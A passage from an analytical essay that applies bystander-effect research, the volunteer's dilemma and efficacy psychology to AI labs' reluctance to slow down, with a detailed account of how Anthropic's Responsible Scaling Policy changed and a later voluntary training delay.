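The first two arguments are different, though people often confuse them. People who say "We should get there first" are claiming that their company lowers the risk, from 22% to 20% in the earlier example. Those who say "Someone else will" are claiming only that leaving would make no difference. If the risk is 22% either way, they can decide based on ambition or curiosity. Elon Musk gave this second kind of reason in June 2025, when he said AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. He added that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it.

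Häggström thinks all four explanations play a part, and he stresses that explaining conduct doesn't excuse it. He also admits that guessing at other people's psychology is risky. His evidence is mostly what executives have said and how their companies began, which can show that a motive is plausible but not how important it is compared with the others.

Yudkowsky and Soares put less weight on incentives and more on ordinary human error. They think AI researchers have grown used to risks that would horrify other engineers. Bridge builders aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI researchers trade double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of extinction. Anaesthetists similarly tolerated a steady death rate for more than two decades because it looked low beside that of surgery, then cut it a hundredfold with a simple set of monitoring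 standards. Yudkowsky and Soares also blame the optimism common among founders. They also point to a selection effect, in which people who fully grasped the danger didn't start AI companies, so the people who run them had already convinced themselves that it would be fine. If so, the industry would have been full of optimists from the start, and nobody need have changed their mind under pressure.

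Their most speculative suggestion is that some executives say AI could kill everyone without feeling that it is true. As evidence they cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They see no grief, horror or urge to prevent the outcome in it. That is a reasonable reading of a flippant remark, but mood is a poor guide to whether someone is acting rightly. Aaronson's friends wanted him to keep doing exactly what he was doing at OpenAI, and only asked why he didn't seem "more sad and defeated" about it. Samuel Marks says he desperately wants to slow down, and he still works at Anthropic.

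A promise made in advance would be better evidence of a lab's motives than the mood of its leaders. A lab that builds only because its rivals won't stop would have strong reason to accept the state lawmakers' invitation to negotiate a joint slowdown, and to say publicly which terms would be enough for it to slow down.

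## Diffusion of responsibility

A person can believe a warning, want someone to act on it and still do nothing, because many other people could act instead. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, because each person feels less responsible as more people share the duty to act. It is one half of what James Blake called the responsibility barrier. Diffusion could affect even people who are sincerely worried about AI and think the danger is serious.

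### The seizure experiment

After Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964, newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched for half an hour without phoning the police. Later researchers have questioned that account. Commentators at the time blamed apathy and city life, but the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané suspected that the number of witnesses was the cause. Each neighbour could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell what those people were doing. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané argued that the duty to help, and any blame for not helping, was then shared among all the witnesses. Each witness could also suppose that somebody had already called.

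To test this, they put students in separate rooms to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student heard one, two or five recorded voices. One was a young man who mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his second turn he began to stammer and choke, and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not ask what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure, and stopped waiting after six minutes.

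| Bystanders, counting the student | Students | Reported before the fit ended | Average time | Chance that at least one of the group reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses the paper's formula for the chance that at least one of n bystanders helps, 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that each one does. By the end of the seizure, a victim with five bystanders would have been about as likely to get help as a victim with one, because the extra people made up for each person's reluctance. But help would have come later. After 45 seconds, lone bystanders had helped in about half of cases, while the calculated chance of help from a group of five was still zero.

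The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and sweating palms, asked whether the victim was all right, and seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help, rather than having decided against it. Questionnaires on alienation, authoritarianism and social responsibility did not predict who would help. Students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but had not been influenced by them, but the results contradict this. Asking the staff of an AI company whether they leave safety to their colleagues may therefore reveal little about whether they do.

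### When the danger is obvious

Thirteen students in a group is a small sample, but many later studies have found the same effect. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when the bystanders knew one another. Fischer and his colleagues think that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster, so they hesitate less, and that other bystanders can offer physical support.

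The Psychologist reported an earlier experiment, led by Fischer, in which participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

Street-camera footage is more encouraging still. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, 16 bystanders were present and about four intervened, for example by pulling an aggressor away or making calming gestures. Each additional bystander raised the odds of someone intervening by about 10%.

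Although three quarters of those present did nothing, the footage shows that a reluctant crowd can contain enough willing people to help a victim. This does not refute Darley and Latané, because the footage cannot show whether the same people would have been more willing to help if they had been alone. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cautions that knowing how often people intervene does not explain why some interventions succeed and others fail. Bystanders pleaded with the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, but he continued.

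AI risk is a poor match for the violent cases. Researchers may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% within a decade, but on an ordinary working day nothing in the office looks like an emergency. Climate change is similar, and in 2009 the psychologists Cynthia Frantz and Stephan Mayer analyzed it using Latané and Darley's later account of helping, in which a bystander must notice the event, see it as an emergency, feel responsible, know what to do and then do it. A bystander who fails at any step does not act, so someone who never feels alarmed will do nothing even without diffusion of responsibility. But the people whose conduct needs explaining here, such as Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon's other former colleagues, passed the first two steps long ago.

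### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann (1985) showed in *Volunteer's Dilemma* that waiting for others to act can result from calculation as well as from a psychological quirk. Suppose that n people each gain b if at least one of them acts, and that each person who acts loses c, which is less than b. For example, during a power cut, the electricity company may make the repair as soon as one household calls. Every household would rather call than stay in the dark, but would prefer that a neighbour called instead.

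Somebody who acts is sure of b − c. Somebody who waits gets b unless all the other n − 1 people also wait. If each person abstains with probability q, that happens with probability q^(n−1), so waiting is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. When everybody behaves alike, the only stable outcome is the one in which acting and waiting are worth the same:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

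The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table shows this chance when the burden of acting, c, is a quarter of the benefit to each person, b.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person abstains | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 16 | 91% | 23% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 25% |

Adding people makes failure more likely, but only up to a limit of c/b, so the cost relative to the benefit matters more than the number of people. If acting cost 1% of the benefit instead of 25%, a group of five would fail only about 0.3% of the time. Diekmann also noticed that each player can expect b − c on average, the same as they would get by always acting, so the chance that a neighbour will call does not raise their expected payoff. They do better if they can talk to each other, because they can agree on who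 will make the call.

The prediction about individuals has held up better than the one about victims. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, Campos-Mercade (2020) ran an experiment in which one participant steadily lost money until a bystander paid a fixed sum to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders paid at once. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. Everyone knew exactly how much the victim was losing, so misreading the situation cannot explain the delay. In a similar experiment with private choices, described in PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect*, people also gave less often as the number of potential helpers rose from one to three to five.

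Yet victims in Campos-Mercade's larger groups got help sooner and more often, contrary to the model's prediction, apparently because people differ in their willingness to help. About 30% of the participants never helped. If everyone else helps eventually, a victim with one bystander gets no help 30% of the time, but a victim with four bystanders gets none less than 1% of the time. Diekmann's formula assumes identical players, so it doesn't account for a larger group's better chance of including someone who will act.

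It also assumes that one volunteer is enough, which is the more serious problem for AI. One is enough for some tasks, such as telling a regulator about an alarming test result, where a second report adds little. But one company that stops training does not stop the others, and if each company does better by continuing no matter what its rivals do, they face a prisoner's dilemma instead. The formula also applies only when a person would be better off acting than if nobody acted, so it does not cover an executive who thinks that a pause would ruin the company and protect nobody.

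### Felt responsibility and climate action

Climate researchers have mostly studied how responsible people feel, rather than how many people share the responsibility. Many start from the norm-activation model, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed in the 1960s and 1970s to explain altruism. In this model, people act when they feel a personal moral obligation, which Schwartz called a personal norm. They feel this obligation when they believe both that inaction will harm others and that they themselves are responsible for preventing the harm. Someone who accepts that flying damages the climate, but holds airlines and governments responsible, has only the first belief, so under this model they would feel little obligation to avoid flying.

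Survey answers fit this pattern. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, the European Commission asked people in the EU who was responsible for tackling climate change. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, so they could name themselves without leaving anyone else out. National governments and the EU each got 56%, business and industry 53%, and "you personally" 35%.

People who do feel responsible tend to do more. A 1987 review by Jody Hines and colleagues, which Bamberg and Möser later updated, found a correlation of 0.33 between felt responsibility and environmental behaviour, though only a handful of studies had measured this relationship. Thijs Bouman and colleagues (2020) analysed European Social Survey answers from about 44,000 people in 23 countries. Those who worried more about climate change felt more personally responsible for reducing it, and those who felt responsible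 were more likely to save energy and support climate policies. Responsibility seems to be one of the links between worry and action, which is where the value-action gap occurs.

A correlation of 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in behaviour, so most of the variation has other sources. These surveys also don't show whether the feeling of responsibility or the behaviour came first. People who have insulated their homes may conclude from having done so that they are responsible people. Linda Steg and Judith de Groot ran experiments in 2010 to test the order and found support for Schwartz's sequence, but they measured intentions, which change more easily than behaviour.

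Schwartz also expected people who felt an obligation to look for a way out of it when acting would require a large sacrifice, and denying responsibility is one of the easiest ways. The belief that "it isn't my job" can therefore result from not wanting to act as well as cause people not to act. The surveys cannot distinguish between the two, and neither can interviews in which engineers assign a risk to another department.

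### Many hands in AI development

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the organisational version of this problem "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to software, using the case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Programming errors, poor testing, missing safety hardware and slow responses to complaints had all contributed, and no single person had caused the deaths.

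Diffusion of responsibility is something a person feels, whereas the problem of many hands makes it hard for outsiders to assign blame even when everybody involved feels guilty. The two problems reinforce each other, since people who expect no blame have one less reason to act.

Software developers build AI products out of parts made by others, including data sets, code libraries and trained models. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) asked 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines. The engineers often thought the guidelines' questions were outside their power, skills or responsibility. Someone who makes a general component may not know what customers will do with it, and someone who uses the component may have no means of inspecting it. Each could reasonably think the other was better placed to deal with the harm.

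In a 2020 study, Will Orr and Jenny Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia and found a milder attitude. The practitioners spread ethical responsibility over the organisations that set the requirements, the people who used the products, and systems that kept changing after release, but they kept a share for themselves. They saw themselves as go-betweens, with more technical knowledge than their employers and less power. That description may be accurate. A junior engineer who leaves a decision to the person with authority to make it is acting differently from the student who stayed by the intercom.

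The most recent evidence concerns AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build them. Fifteen described limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's component or fell outside their own role. One said "I'm the tech guy", left reproducibility failures to the organisation, and called regulation "not really my concern". Another had a product that combined parts built by "different teams", so when the agent did something wrong, it was hard to tell whose part had failed. A third depended on a tool whose makers did not consider its security flaw a priority, so the developer had to work around it.

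The developers also disagreed about how much responsibility the user bears. One thought the office worker using the agent was to blame if it worked badly, while another said nobody should lose their job over an agent's mistake.

All 35 developers had experience with such risks, so developers in general may take less responsibility than these did. Unclear ownership was also just one of several obstacles. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, and twelve mentioned the loss of performance. According to Lee and colleagues, developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success, and it was harder to get priority for a risk that nobody owned. Better-defined roles would help with that, but they would not reduce the engineering work or the loss of performance.

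These three studies concern everyday failures such as unfair decisions, leaked data and unreliable agents, and none examines frontier lab staff who worry about extinction. They show that a harm can end up being no team's responsibility even when it is familiar and the company has an ethics board, as IBM does.

### Whom experts hold responsible

Outsiders find it easier to say who should act than developers do. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 who should act on 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated seven groups from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible") for the risks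 they knew about.

Developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3. The order was reversed for vulnerability, with users and the public at 4 or 5 and developers at 3 or 4. Saeri and his co-authors point out that this separation is normal. Airline passengers are most exposed to a crash, and engineers and regulators have to prevent it. In aviation, though, mandatory standards and legal liability give engineers strong reasons to prevent crashes, while such rules for AI are new or missing.

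The scores combine who ought to act, who is able to act, and whose failure would let the harm happen. An expert who thinks only developers have the skill to fix a problem could therefore give them the same 5 as an expert who thinks they are morally at fault. The panel may also lean towards concern, since some members had volunteered. Even so, the result makes it hard for a frontier lab to argue that the duty falls mainly on others.

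The experts' ratings do not show which of the two leading groups should act first. The scale let experts give a 5 to as many groups as they liked, just as Eurobarometer let people name several culprits. Two groups with "primary" responsibility can each wait for the other. One expert held governments even more responsible than companies because governments are ultimately responsible for protecting the public. Another thought the emphasis belonged on the developers upstream. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many share responsibility and no one ends up holding it. They add that competition can weaken both groups, because it puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to lobby for looser rules.

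### Passing the responsibility on

The public record contains many examples of such waiting. Frontier labs have pointed to governments, by calling for licensing, and to each other, by making any pause conditional on what their rivals do. They have also pointed to their customers, as OpenAI did when it lobbied over the EU's AI Act and Dario Amodei did when journalists asked him about the strike in Iran.

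Governments and lawmakers have passed responsibility back to the companies. Governments first relied on their voluntary promises, and then the five American state lawmakers asked them to negotiate a slowdown themselves. Governments also wait for one another, as Britain is doing with its AI law.

Users look to both to act. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, two thirds used AI regularly and 70% thought it needed regulation. Users have the best case for passing the responsibility on, because no single user can inspect a model or affect how a company trains it, and the Delphi experts did not expect them to.

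Most of these positions are defensible individually. A company cannot bind its competitors, and a country's law stops at its border. But together they leave the labs waiting for law, lawmakers waiting for the labs or for other countries, and the public waiting for both. This does not prove diffusion of responsibility, because people who know the duty is theirs may still, as a bargaining position, say in public that someone else should go first. To show diffusion, a researcher would need evidence that officials or executives felt less obliged to act because others could, and nobody has published a study of them that measures this.

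### Few labs, and everybody knows their names

Diffusion of responsibility is probably weak at the top of the AI industry. In the seizure experiment, the students were anonymous, could not see what the others were doing, and had no particular duty to the victim. The heads of frontier labs are few and famous, and each can see within days what the others have released, so none of them can assume that a rival has quietly dealt with the problem.

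Assigning a duty to one person can almost eliminate the bystander effect. In 1975 the psychologist Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio on a New York beach. When the owner had asked a neighbour to watch the radio, 95% of neighbours tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% when the owner had only asked for a light. Each company that signed the Seoul commitments had likewise promised by name to publish its own framework, so none could have expected another to do it instead. Most still failed to meet the first deadline in full, and low priority or unwillingness explains that failure better than diffusion of responsibility does.

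Statements by lab leaders and staff also count against diffusion of responsibility as an explanation. A person affected by diffusion assumes that somebody else will deal with the problem. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic who raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, which is closer to claiming too much responsibility than too little. The common remark that someone else will build it anyway expresses a different belief, because it concerns who will do the harm, not who will prevent it.

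Diffusion of responsibility can occur even in small groups. In the seizure experiment, adding one other listener cut reporting from 85% to 62%, and in Diekmann's model people start waiting for each other once there are two of them. Labs might well wait for each other to do work that would benefit all of them, such as designing a way to verify a joint slowdown, because one good proposal could be enough and whoever writes it has to do the work.

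Diffusion of responsibility fits individual AI companies better than the industry as a whole. Everybody knows which firm trained a given model, but hundreds of people worked on it, and each saw only part of the evidence about its safety. They have an advantage over the students in Darley and Latané's experiment because they know one another and can talk. But their employers have done little to settle whose job it is to object. Of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, only Anthropic's gave any detail about an executive responsible for risk.

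## The belief that acting alone changes nothing

An employee who knows it is their job to object may still keep quiet if they think objecting would achieve nothing. The heads of frontier labs express the same belief about their companies. They rarely say that preventing a catastrophe is somebody else's job, but they often say that it would do no good for their company to stop alone.

### Three kinds of efficacy

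Psychologists divide perceived efficacy into three beliefs. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can take an action, response efficacy is the belief that the action would work, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group acting together could succeed.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab thinks the next model is dangerous and considers refusing to work on it. She has low self-efficacy if she is sure her refusal would delay the release but feels unable to refuse because her visa depends on the job. Only her response efficacy is low if she is free to refuse, and confident that a hundred engineers refusing together would stop the release, but expects a colleague to take over her work the same day. She lacks collective efficacy if she is the one person who understands a key system, so her refusal would certainly delay this model, but she believes the staff could never change the company's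 course, however many of them joined in. Legal protection for her visa would help only in the first case.

### How well efficacy predicts climate action

In 2019, Anne van Valkengoed and Linda Steg published the main review of what motivates people to adapt to climate change by preparing for floods, heat and storms. They combined 106 studies from 23 countries and compared 13 possible motives. The four strongest were self-efficacy, response efficacy, negative feelings such as worry, and the belief that other people were preparing too. Knowledge and past experience of disasters mattered less. Even the strongest motives correlated only modestly with behaviour, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so each accounted for about 4% to 9% of the variation.

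Adaptation is also the easy case, because people who buy sandbags protect their own houses whatever the neighbours do, while people who cut emissions share the benefit with the whole world. For environmental behaviour in general, the meta-analysis by Bamberg and Möser found a correlation of 0.30 between acting and feeling in control of the action, which is close to self-efficacy. Response efficacy seems to matter most for policy support. In 2022 Magnus Bergquist and colleagues pooled 89 data sets from 33 countries on support for climate taxes and laws, and found that of 15 factors, the best predictors were the beliefs that a policy was fair and that it would work. A 2008 meta-analysis by Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between collective efficacy and taking part in protests and similar action, though most of the action studied was not about climate.

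The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Philipp Jugert and colleagues (2016) found that strengthening people's belief in their group's power increased their intentions to protect the environment, apparently by making them more confident in themselves. But Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries, including one that described successful collective action, such as the repair of the ozone layer. None of the 11 made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for real trees. A few minutes of reading may not be enough to change people's belief in their group's power, or that belief may affect action less than the correlations suggest.

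### "I couldn't have made a difference anyway"

As with felt responsibility, the causation behind these correlations could also run the other way. In a social dilemma, each person does better by holding back, but everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does. People who hold back in such games tend to rate contributions as less useful than people who give do. They may have held back because they expected to achieve little, or they may have come to believe that contributing achieves little because they held back.

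Norbert Kerr and Cynthia Kaufman-Gilliland tested whether people play down their own influence to justify not contributing, in a 1997 paper whose title begins "..and besides, I probably couldn't have made a difference anyway". They used a laboratory game, in which the experimenter decides how much a contribution helps and so knows how much influence a participant has. They found support for the idea. This doesn't rule out the ordinary explanation, that people don't contribute because they believe it would make no difference, and the two could both be true of the same person.

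When someone says that acting alone would change nothing, they may be judging accurately or making an excuse, and their behaviour gives evidence, though not proof, of which it is. Someone who really regrets being powerless has good reason to look for others to act with, for example by offering a conditional commitment (a promise to act if others do), which binds them to little if the others refuse. They should also act when success becomes more likely. And their estimate of their own influence should stay the same whether they are turning down a sacrifice or claiming credit. A company that describes itself as an industry leader to recruits and as a helpless competitor to critics needs to explain the difference.

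### If I don't, someone else will

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument that acting alone changes nothing in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He separated two claims that people treat as one: that one's own contribution is too small to matter, and that somebody else would do the same thing anyway.

Glover argued against the idea that unnoticeable harms count for nothing. He imagined a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. If unnoticeable harms counted for nothing, the bandits would have done nothing wrong the second time. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction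 of the harm.

Some harms increase in steps, and a small chance of triggering a large step can matter as much as causing a small harm for certain. In Shelly Kagan's 2011 example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Each customer has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so each purchase adds one chicken on average. Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains are full of waste and spare stock, so the true chance may be far below 1 in 25. Kagan's arithmetic is right, but applying it to a real case requires measuring that chance.

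The argument that "someone else will do it if I don't" is strongest when a replacement would do the same work as well and as quickly. Refusing then changes nothing, and anyone who judges acts only by their results has no reason to refuse. The philosopher Jonathan Glover took this argument seriously. The opposing principle, which he named after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, is that people should refuse to let evil come into the world through them, whatever others do. Glover worried that this puts their own moral purity ahead of other people's welfare. The replacement argument is usually weak on the facts, though, because replacements are seldom certain or identical, they take time to find, and a public refusal can influence people who were undecided.

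### One emitter and one lab

One person's emissions have a larger effect than most people assume. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that every 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted would cause one extra death by 2100, and that three and a half average Americans emit that much in their lifetimes, so each would cause about 0.3 of a death. Giving up a flight that emits one tonne would save about 1/4,400 of a life, which is small but not zero, even if it didn't change what any airline or government did.

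Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so none of them can claim that its own contribution is too small to matter. They have to argue instead that if they stopped, rivals would take their place. This argument is stronger for an AI lab than for a household that drives less to cut emissions, because the household's neighbours hardly drive more as a result, while a lab's customers, staff and chips become available to its rivals within months.

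Rivals and governments pay attention to what a leading lab does, which counts against the belief that acting alone changes nothing. Whether a lab can influence them is a factual question, and Anthropic has unintentionally run the closest thing to a test of it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out levels of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models whenever the company's ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures. The wording was still strong in May 2025, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the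 policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

The policy had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed or was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the American government to act.

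Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. The table covers the policy up to version 3.4, the latest.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards lagged |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Made thresholds and tests more flexible; widened the exception for reckless rivals |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | 31 March and 14 May 2025 | Clarified thresholds; excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard |
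| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; added public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Stated that Anthropic remained free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the trust that helps to oversee the company request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the threshold for automated AI research; required only 200 or more staff to see full risk reports |

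### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's reasons covered all three kinds of efficacy. On response efficacy, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

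On self-efficacy, Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement of the change that the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. On collective efficacy, the company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness.

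These reasons don't all support the same conclusion. If a company can't protect a model from theft, that is a reason not to build the model, and the 2023 policy treated it as one. It becomes a reason to drop the promise only if pausing would also do no good, so the case for version 3.0 rests mostly on response efficacy. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones take over "has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for.

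Williams and Freund mention another reason, unrelated to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a motive not to declare it.

### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections on its own, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The policy moves security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves into the industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

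Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which it grades its own progress but which it does not treat as binding. It has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, so this is better evidence of effort than of safety. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the October roadmap also added a plan for policy proposals on the speed of AI development.

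An appendix still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two cases. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic can't. These conditions are sensible for a company that fears being the only one to stop. But Anthropic itself decides whether they are met, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

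"Highly capable" is also a very high bar, because it means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools have made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress is steady or slowing. Counting that speedup alone might have brought the threshold closer. Outside the appendix, the company says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

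### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say that people relied on the old commitment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When somebody complained online that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic benefited from the impression that the commitment was firm, because people relied on it when deciding whether to support the company. He and others also remember earlier assurances from staff that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it now does.

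Anthropic's earlier policy always allowed for revision and contained the exception about rivals. The company's defenders can point to both, but the exception is a weak defence. It applied when another developer had passed a threshold first or was about to, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared had not arisen. As Mowshowitz points out, the new policy would let Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold.

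Some critics still think Anthropic was right to drop the promise. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, but that people who break promises should answer for it. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind; kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding; or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. But they still see a loss, because a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have spurred others to act. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

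### Evidence that rivals follow

Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy contains evidence against the idea that one lab acting alone changes nothing. It lists several successes of the old policy: OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, some companies built similar filters against biological weapons, and the same principles informed laws in California, New York and the European Union.

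Anthropic probably sped up the adoption of safety frameworks, which others were also pushing for. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind eight months after. Google DeepMind's came days before the Seoul summit, where 16 companies promised to write one. The British government had been asking developers for safety policies since before the Bletchley summit, and METR was promoting the idea to the industry.

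A company can also influence others to weaken their safety commitments. In April 2025, six months after Anthropic widened its exception for reckless rivals, OpenAI added a similar one to its own framework. OpenAI may have reached the idea independently, since any company in a race would find it attractive. But Williams and Freund fear that others will now treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their promises without adding any new reporting.

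In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits turn down other firms and tell them they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those firms almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls such effects "very strong". In June 2026, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab would only change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). Both claims can be true, even though together they look like the warning sign described earlier, in which a company claims strong influence when taking credit and weak influence when facing a sacrifice. Rivals copied things that cost them little, such as safety frameworks, and Anthropic says that even its own biological safeguards came at "reasonable costs". Nobody has yet shown that a rival would copy something as expensive as a pause.

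An invented example shows how much influence a pause would need. Suppose that a lone pause which nobody copied would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 22%, as in the earlier example of a careful lab leaving the race, and that a pause which set off a joint slowdown would cut it to 10%. If p is the chance that others follow, pausing lowers the expected risk when

10p > 2(1 − p), so p > 1/6

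Under these figures, a company should pause alone if it sees more than about a 17% chance that other companies will follow, even if the pause would probably fail. A company therefore can't justify carrying on just by saying that a pause probably wouldn't work. It would have to roughly estimate the chance of success and the harm a failed pause would do.

### A delay without a promise

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic slowed down on its own anyway. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models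 to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and that it might extend the delay in January.

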